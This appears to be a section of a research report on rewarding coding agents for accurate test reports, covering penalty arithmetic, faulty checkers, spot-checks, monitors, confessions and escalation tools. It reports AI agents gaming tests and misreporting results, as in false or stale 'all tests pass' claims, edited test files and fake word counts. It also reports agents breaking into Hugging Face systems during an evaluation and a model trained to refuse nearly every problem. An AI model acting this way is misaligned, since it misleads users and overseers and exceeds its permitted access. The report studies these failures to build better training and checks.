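An agent that is penalized for refuted claims can lower its risk by claiming less. At the end of the example project, the agent would lose 4 points for writing "All tests pass". It would lose none for writing "The parser now works as requested", which is at least as misleading, because that sentence doesn't mention tests. A full account of the 89 passes, the skip on test B and the later edit would score no higher than this vague sentence.

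The bonus for accurate reports gives the agent a reason to be specific, but only when it is fairly sure of the result. If the agent assigns probability c to the tests passing, claiming that they pass earns c − 4(1 − c) on average. This is positive only if c is above 80%, so an agent that is 70% sure does better to say nothing.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that a heavy penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering almost entirely. They trained a small model on school mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so by their formula answering should score better on average than "I don't know" as long as the deduction is below about 2.3. With a deduction of about 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" to nearly every problem. In the one run with a deduction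 of about 3, it still kept answering, possibly because its accuracy improved during training.

Unlike that model, a coding agent can run the tests to find out. If it has edited a file since its last run and is 90% sure that the tests still pass, claiming that they do without rerunning them earns 0.5 on average. Rerunning them and reporting the result earns the full bonus of 1, whether they pass or fail. The scheme therefore discourages stale reports. The honest statement "I have not run the tests since my last edit" should earn neither a bonus nor a penalty. If it earned the bonus, the agent could stop testing and still collect the bonus.

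Some evidence suggests that rewarding agents for passing tests already encourages them to run tests. In FrogNano's evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts with at least one checking step rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% after. Among attempts at the same training task, successful ones were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed ones to include a test run after the final edit. A penalty on reports would probably not reverse this, because an agent that tests less is more likely to submit code that fails.

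Narrower claims are harder to prevent. "The 90 parser tests pass" is less risky than a claim about 1,200 tests, so a penalty encourages the agent to make the narrower claim even if the user asked about the whole suite. The trainer can decide which tests the report must cover and require a structured report with the command, the counts, the version of the code and any new skips. Each correct item could add a quarter of a point, and each missing item could subtract a full point. The agent would then lose more by leaving out the skip on B than it could gain from the other three items. The agent could still write that it had not run the tests. It would then lose the bonus, but this would not count as an omission.

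*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives a practical reason to require evidence. It trained a model to judge whether programs were acceptable. When the reward depended only on the verdict, it rose during training, but accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The final design gives little credit for correctly rejecting a program unless the model also finds an input on which the program fails. The paper also examines a penalty for wrongly accepting a program. This is similar to penalizing a false claim that "all tests pass", although the model was judging programs it was given, not reporting on its own work.

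A perfect score for the test section of a report leaves the rest unchecked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for OpenCode. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, although the test had not used OpenCode's real services. If training rewarded only accurate test reports, this agent would get full marks for the test result, and the assurance would not affect its score. Such training could even shift exaggeration to the unscored parts of the report.

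### When the verdict is wrong

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and the checker penalises 95% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Among 10,000 claims, it penalises 475 of the 500 false ones and 475 of the 9,500 true ones, so half of all penalties fall on true claims.

With the bonus of 1 and the penalty of 4, training still rewards true claims about the tests, which earn 0.75 on average, and penalizes false ones, which earn −3.75. Without the bonus, a true claim would lose 0.2 on average, so the agent would score higher by making no claim.

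Wrong verdicts do more damage when they are concentrated in a few projects. In a project with the 12 flaky tests considered earlier, a checker that never reruns a failed test wrongly refutes 21.5% of honest reports. The average reward for a true claim is then slightly below zero, even with the bonus, and the agent may learn to avoid making claims about tests in that project.

As training makes false claims rarer, a larger share of penalties also falls on true reports. If false claims fall from 5% to 1% of reports and the checker stays the same, that share rises from half to 84%. A checker that was good enough at the start may therefore need to improve as the agent becomes more honest. With 5% false claims, cutting wrong refutations from 5% to 1% of true reports would reduce the share of penalties that falls on true reports from half to a sixth.

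Simple detection rules can be far less reliable than this invented checker. Kim and colleagues used rules to search 2,499 of FrogNano's evaluation attempts for signs of cheating. The rules flagged 546 attempts, but a panel of language models confirmed only 31 of them (5.7%). The rules were deliberately broad, and the panel was meant to remove false alarms. A trainer who penalised every flagged attempt would have penalised 515 that the panel did not consider cheating.

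Verdicts on reports can be wrong too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* withdrew two of its 15 provisional flags for overclaiming. One was for a message in which Claude Code began by saying that the two requested functions were not implemented and asked the user for a decision. A penalty based on that flag would have discouraged behaviour that a trainer wants.

*The Verification Horizon* explains that when agents are rewarded for passing tests, tests that accept wrong solutions reinforce bad behaviour, and tests that reject correct ones punish good behaviour. Some of its training tasks had tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output. Tasks that the model never solved were more often faulty, so a task with no successes isn't necessarily difficult. After the Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, a model trained on the rest did better on two of three benchmarks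 and about equally well on the third.

When the verdict is undetermined, the trainer should neither reward nor penalize the agent. The trainer can repeat the check or leave the attempt out of training. Du and colleagues similarly report a failed set-up separately instead of scoring it as zero.

### Checking only some of the reports

A trainer who can't afford to rerun the whole suite after every attempt can check a random share of them and believe the remaining reports. Suppose an honest admission of failure earns 0. A false claim gains g if nobody checks it and loses L if the checker catches it. If the trainer checks a share q of the reports and the checker makes no mistakes, a false claim earns on average

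(1 − q) × g − q × L.

Suppose a false claim that tests passed earns a reward g if it goes unchecked and incurs a penalty L if a rerun exposes it, while admitting failure earns nothing. Honesty then has the higher expected reward when the share of reports checked, q, is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, the trainer has to check more than 20% of reports, or just over 21% if the checker catches only 95% of the false claims it examines. If it catches all of them, a reward of 0.5 for admitting failure lowers the threshold to 10%, because the agent then gains less by lying.

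The formula describes an average over many claims, and learning from rare penalties is much noisier. If the trainer checks 25% of reports, safely above the limit, a false claim loses 0.25 on average, but three out of four still earn a full point. FrogNano's training used 256 attempts for each model update, so if 5% ended with a false claim, there would be about 13 false claims per update. In a third of such updates, the checker would catch no more than two, and the false claims would earn more than they lost. Each of these updates makes false claims more likely, so the next set of attempts may contain more.

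A larger penalty makes this problem worse. With L = 99, the formula requires checks on just over 1% of reports. But in about 88% of updates with 13 false claims, the trainer would check none of them and reward them all. Checking every report and deducting only 0.25 for a false claim gives the same average loss as the 25% scheme, without the variation caused by random checks. At the invented prices for the example project, checking only a quarter of 10,000 attempts saves $525, which may not be worth the noisier training.

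The trainer should choose which reports to check after the agent has finished, so the agent can't adapt its report. It also makes sense to check suspicious reports more often, as long as every report has some chance of being checked.

### Monitoring how the agent got its result

FrogNano's detector has a category for unverified success claims, which covers cases where the agent says in its closing message that tests pass but the visible record contains no passing run. If the test output is cut off in the record, the judging model has to answer "unclear". Kim and colleagues use this category only for reporting, and it can't make an attempt count as cheating. This is reasonable for a study of cheating, since a false claim in the closing message can't change the test score. It also means that the agent wasn't penalized for such a claim in training. The category would also miss the example project,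 because the agent there had a passing run, though a stale one.

One published record shows why a rerun may not be enough to judge an agent's report. While working on a Django bug, FrogNano downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub and tried to run the relevant test, but pytest was not installed. The command still returned exit code zero because the output was piped through `head`. FrogNano ended with the message "Fix verified correct. Task complete." Its solution passed the hidden tests and received the full reward. Most of the attempt's 64 steps are missing from the published record, so the agent may have run the test another way. If it didn't, a reward based only on rerunning the tests would still have counted the report as accurate. The case also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no attempted cheating succeeded.

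*The Verification Horizon* describes a training run that penalised agents for how they passed the tests. A monitor checked the commands, network requests and edits from each attempt for patterns such as searching for the original pull request. When it found one, it reduced the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing model examined recent attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

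| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Training with the monitor lowered total passes by nearly 8 percentage points, but almost all the remaining passes came from attempts that the monitor did not flag as suspicious. The same monitor both trained the model and counted its cheating, so the table counts any trick it missed as honest work, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The monitor also checked only the agent's actions, so this run doesn't show whether similar penalties would make reports more truthful.

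### Confessions

No published training run from 2026 seems to reward a coding agent for reporting test results accurately, although companies don't disclose everything they do. The closest published method is in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, gives the model's assessment of whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

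A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It printed these numbers after its sentences even though the sentences didn't match them, much as an agent might print a false test count. It admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

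In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model disobeyed. If it disobeyed in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in about a fifth of those. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The main answers got higher scores from this judge while their true quality fell. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting to fooling the judge was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

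The confession method would leave a coding agent's false claim that "all tests pass" in its main report, and the user would see the truth only by asking for a confession. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, and describes the experiments as small. For test reports, a trainer could improve the method by scoring the confession against a rerun and the command record, which would rely less on another model's judgement.

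### Giving the agent a way to report faulty tests

Some agents cheat because a faulty test rejects every correct solution. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would report the fault if they had an official way to do so. She used nine of *EvilGenie*'s programming problems with faulty tests and eight models from five companies. Some runs included a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, and some included a written policy against editing test files or copying expected outputs. Each condition had 360 runs, with each model attempting each problem five times.

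| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, only two of the eight models still cheated, both of them Google Gemini models. The models solved about as many problems as before. A single sentence in the instructions telling agents not to cheat worked less well than the policy, reducing cheating only to 16.9%.

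In 153 of 154 cases, the agent's report identified the actual fault in the test. Agents had often noticed problems without telling anyone. Their reasoning or code comments mentioned a concern about the tests in 44.3% of all runs, but their submitted answers did so in only 11.8%.

Agents received the tool with instructions that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so it is hard to separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being told to use it. Nine problems are also too few to show how well the method works elsewhere. Gomez counts any edit to the test files as cheating, even when the submitted solution was correct, so a user might have welcomed some of the behaviour in the table.

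None of these models was trained in the study, so it doesn't show whether a reward would have the same effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation that included impossible tasks. As Gomez notes, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) proposes a similar approach for training, with graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Such a grader would have to confirm that the task is broken. Otherwise, an agent could earn the reward by blaming the tests whenever its own code failed. Gomez could check the reports against a list of known faults, but for an ordinary project, someone would have to investigate each one.

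## What does a confirmed pass show about the code?

A confirmed pass shows that the code produced the results the tests require for the inputs they use. The code can still fail on other inputs, and the tests can require the wrong result. One repair to a flush command passed its official test even though the command still did nothing. Tests are more likely to require the wrong result when the same agent writes both the code and the tests.

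### One misreading in both code and test

Suppose the user of the example project asks for the parser to accept page ranges, so that "2-5" means pages 2 to 5. The agent adds a function and a test:

```python
def parse_range(text):
    start, end = text.split("-")
    return list(range(int(start), int(end)))

def test_parse_range():
    assert parse_range("2-5") == [2, 3, 4]
```

Suppose an agent writes a function to select pages 2 to 5 and uses `range(2, 5)`. Python's `range` stops before its second number, so the function returns only pages 2, 3 and 4. The agent believes the user wants this, and its test expects the same three pages. The test passes for the agent and again when the checker reruns it, so the agent's report is true even though the function leaves out page 5.

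Most methods for finding altered tests can't help here. The function is new, so the checker has no original test to restore. Mutation testing would give the test a high score, because most faults planted in the function would change the list. To find the mistake, someone has to read the request independently and write down what "2-5" should produce. The function also crashes if the text is just "7", and no test covers that case.

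Hamdi and colleagues describe a real case of a shared misreading, in a task about a material that strengthens as it deforms. The model Kimi K3 used the same wrong interpretation of one of the material's parameters in its program and in its tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) studies an agent that writes its own tests and uses their results to improve its code. In most of the agent's failures, the final code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's held-out tests. In fewer than 10% of the failures, the agent either damaged correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to keep faulty code.

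In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the problem was missing tests rather than a shared misreading. One of the services had to remember each user's place in a long list of results. The agent's code did this correctly in every run, but the agent's tests never checked it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the place to a login session instead of the user, all the agent's tests still passed, while the independent tests caught the fault. Rerunning the agent's tests would therefore have confirmed a pass for both the correct and faulty versions.

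The gaps can be much larger in a big program. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote `make`, a tool that builds software from a file of instructions. All the agent-written tests passed, but at first the new version could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug.

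### Changed lines that no test runs

A project's existing tests can't be based on the agent's misunderstanding of a new request, but they may not run the new code at all. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied changes that developers had merged from five coding agents. They ran each project's suite without the agent's test changes and recorded which of the agent's new or changed lines the tests executed.

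| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests measured | 1,664 | 213 |
| Changed lines that existing tests executed | 27.0% | 61.5% |
| Pull requests in which they executed no changed line | 64.8% | not stated |
| Gain from the agent's own tests, where it changed any | 9.6 points | 15.6 points |

If no changed line runs, a pass shows only that the change hasn't broken anything the tests cover, not that the change works. The agents' own tests often didn't help, since only 22.5% of the Python pull requests with test changes gained any coverage. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that didn't run the lines it had changed.

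Tests missed 81% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks, so a pass gives the least evidence about how the program handles errors. They also missed 58% of new import lines, which normally run as soon as Python loads a file. This suggests the tests never loaded many of the changed files. The researchers could build and measure only 34 of the 55 Python projects they selected, so the figures may not hold for Python projects in general.

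A checker can collect the same information during an ordinary rerun and list the changed lines that no test executed. However, an executed line can still be wrong. The test for page ranges runs every line of the function and still passes when the function returns the wrong answer.

### Twenty requests in a row

An undetected mistake matters more when later work depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure this. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the developers made, and the tests they added for it serve as hidden tests. A language model wrote the requests from those tests, and models from three companies checked the wording against the tests.

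The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting with the code as it stood after the previous request. When it submits, a separate container runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows even if tests failed. A chain of requests is complete if the code passes every hidden test after the last request.

Ten agents attempted each chain eight times. On average they completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The same agents complete about 95% of requests when they handle them one at a time on human-written code. At that rate, 20 independent requests would all succeed only 36% of the time, so a small error rate per request explains much of the lower completion rate on chains. In just under 40% of attempts, the agents completed the chain without failing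 a request or breaking an earlier test. The other completed chains contained failures that the agent later repaired.

A mistake also makes the next request harder. Cuadron and Gupta took requests that followed a failed one and had the same model retry them on the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of these requests on its own faulty code and 5.6% on the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% and 13.5%, respectively. The difference for Claude Fable 5 was smaller, 21.8% against 13.1%, and could be due to chance.

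The agents ran a test tool before 97% of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Most submissions that followed a pass were therefore correct, but a pass barely helped to distinguish correct submissions from incorrect ones.

An appendix covers what agents claimed before submitting, using earlier runs by five models in which a single conversation continued through the chain until the first failure. For each model, the researchers sampled 60 requests that failed the hidden tests and 60 that passed. The table gives the share of requests in which the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success.

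| Model | Requests that failed the hidden tests | Requests that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| All five | 61.3% | 49.7% |

A passing run followed by a claim of success was more common among failed requests than successful ones. The difference is large for Fable 5 and almost absent for Kimi K3, and it depends partly on how much closing text a model writes. It would therefore be wrong to treat such a claim as a warning sign, but it clearly isn't evidence of success either. The 61.3% represents 184 failed requests. In 93 of them, the last passing run used the project's own suite, and a checker who reran that suite would normally have confirmed the claim.

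Sometimes the agent's own test output contained a reason not to call the request finished. In at least 43 of the 300 failed requests, that output listed a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary without the names of failing tests.

In other cases, the visible tests did not reveal the problem. One chain uses cleo, a library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 added three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. The next request was to make the decorators work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that they had just been added, decided that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. It correctly reported that all 41 application tests passed. The hidden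 test for the new request also passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered a command.

### What one message from outside changes

Cuadron and Gupta then ran the chains again with minimal help. After each of the first 19 requests, if hidden tests for the requests so far were failing, they told the agent that verification had failed, without naming the tests, and gave it one round to repair the work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

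The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point. Each repair began in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out again what it had built. More specific feedback might work better. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests raised the share of mistakes repaired in one round from about 30% to about 46%.

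Ordinary users don't have the hidden tests that produced the message, and review by a second model can't easily replace them. When the ten models reviewed finished code, the lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### Tests that cover every requirement

In *FeatureArc*, a pass on the agent's own tests barely predicted a pass on the hidden ones. After a passing self-test, 52.7% of stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 45.2% after a failing one. The gap was similar when comparing agents on the same stage of the same task, at 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

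More thorough tests helped only to a degree. When an agent's checks exercised every requirement in the specification, the stage passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks exercised only some. The researchers examined 239 failed stages in which the checks covered every requirement, the self-tests passed, and no failure in the previous stage could explain the result. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation caused another 24.3%. A test can therefore address the right requirement and still expect the wrong answer, as in the page-range example.

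Vague specifications don't seem to explain this. In a sample of 60 such stages, the researchers checked the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. A specification stated that expectation outright in 34 cases. It followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the project's existing code in the remaining 14.

Agents also tended to dismiss failures as unrelated or already present. They did so in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, but they had first run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. A checker can make this comparison by running the test on both the starting and final versions.

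### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Even hidden tests are an incomplete standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged years earlier. Even after an adjustment for this, about half of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would not be merged.

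The maintainers could reject a working patch for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, although The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so "about half" describes older agents. A confirmed pass still doesn't show whether the code fits the project. PatchDiff can expose some functional errors that the tests miss, but it can't assess style.

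### Sound code that fails faulty tests

Tests can also reject code that does what the user asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

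Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, and some requests omitted or misstated what the tests checked. But the 30% also includes tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. Reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks in which a sound solution might fail. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, reports a similar 15% to 24%. One of its examples is tests that require the exact class names the developers chose.

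Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests are weak or because the models guess or have memorized the expected details.

METR found fewer wrong rejections on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tasks. In its study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be several times higher. BOBA-Bench also appears to reject valid work. A model that reran the doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to problems with the hidden tests, so the 51% may understate what the agents can do.

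An outdated test can even lead an agent to break working code. In another BOBA-Bench chain, an early request called for printing a name followed by a space and a bracket, with no colon, and Fable 5 implemented it. Two of the project's old tests still required the colon, because the developers' updated versions were among the hidden tests. While working on a later, unrelated request, the agent noticed the two failures and confirmed that they predated its work on that request. It then put the colon back and reported "All 87 tests pass". A rerun would have confirmed the report, but the code no longer met the earlier request.

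A failed hidden test counts against the code only if the request, the documentation or the existing code implies the behaviour the test checks for. A mistaken rejection does little harm if it only prompts another look at the work. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct submissions at random, and the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. A mistaken rejection is more serious if the checker records it as a false report.

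### When the stated claim is enough

If the aim is to find out whether an agent's test reports are reliable, or to reward accurate ones, a rerun should check only what the agent claimed. An agent that says the tests pass hasn't claimed that the code is correct, so it would be unfair to call its report false because a test it never saw fails.

A confirmed pass can also be most of what the user needs. If the user asks the agent to reorganise the parser without changing its behaviour, the existing tests describe the behaviour to preserve, so a pass is strong evidence that the behaviour is unchanged if the tests run the reorganised lines and check their results. A pass may also be enough when a maintainer will review and try out the change before anyone uses it, since the rerun only has to keep out work that isn't ready for review.

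A confirmed pass isn't enough when the agent has added new behaviour and written the only tests for it, especially if the next request will build on the result. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run such work or try the feature before making the next request. For page ranges, a user can enter "2-5" and count the pages. For a larger feature, someone other than the agent can write a few tests from the request before looking at the code. Running them costs very little. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each hidden check in BOBA-Bench uses about a tenth of a cent of computing time. That estimate doesn't include the work of writing the tests, which requires someone to decide what the program should do.
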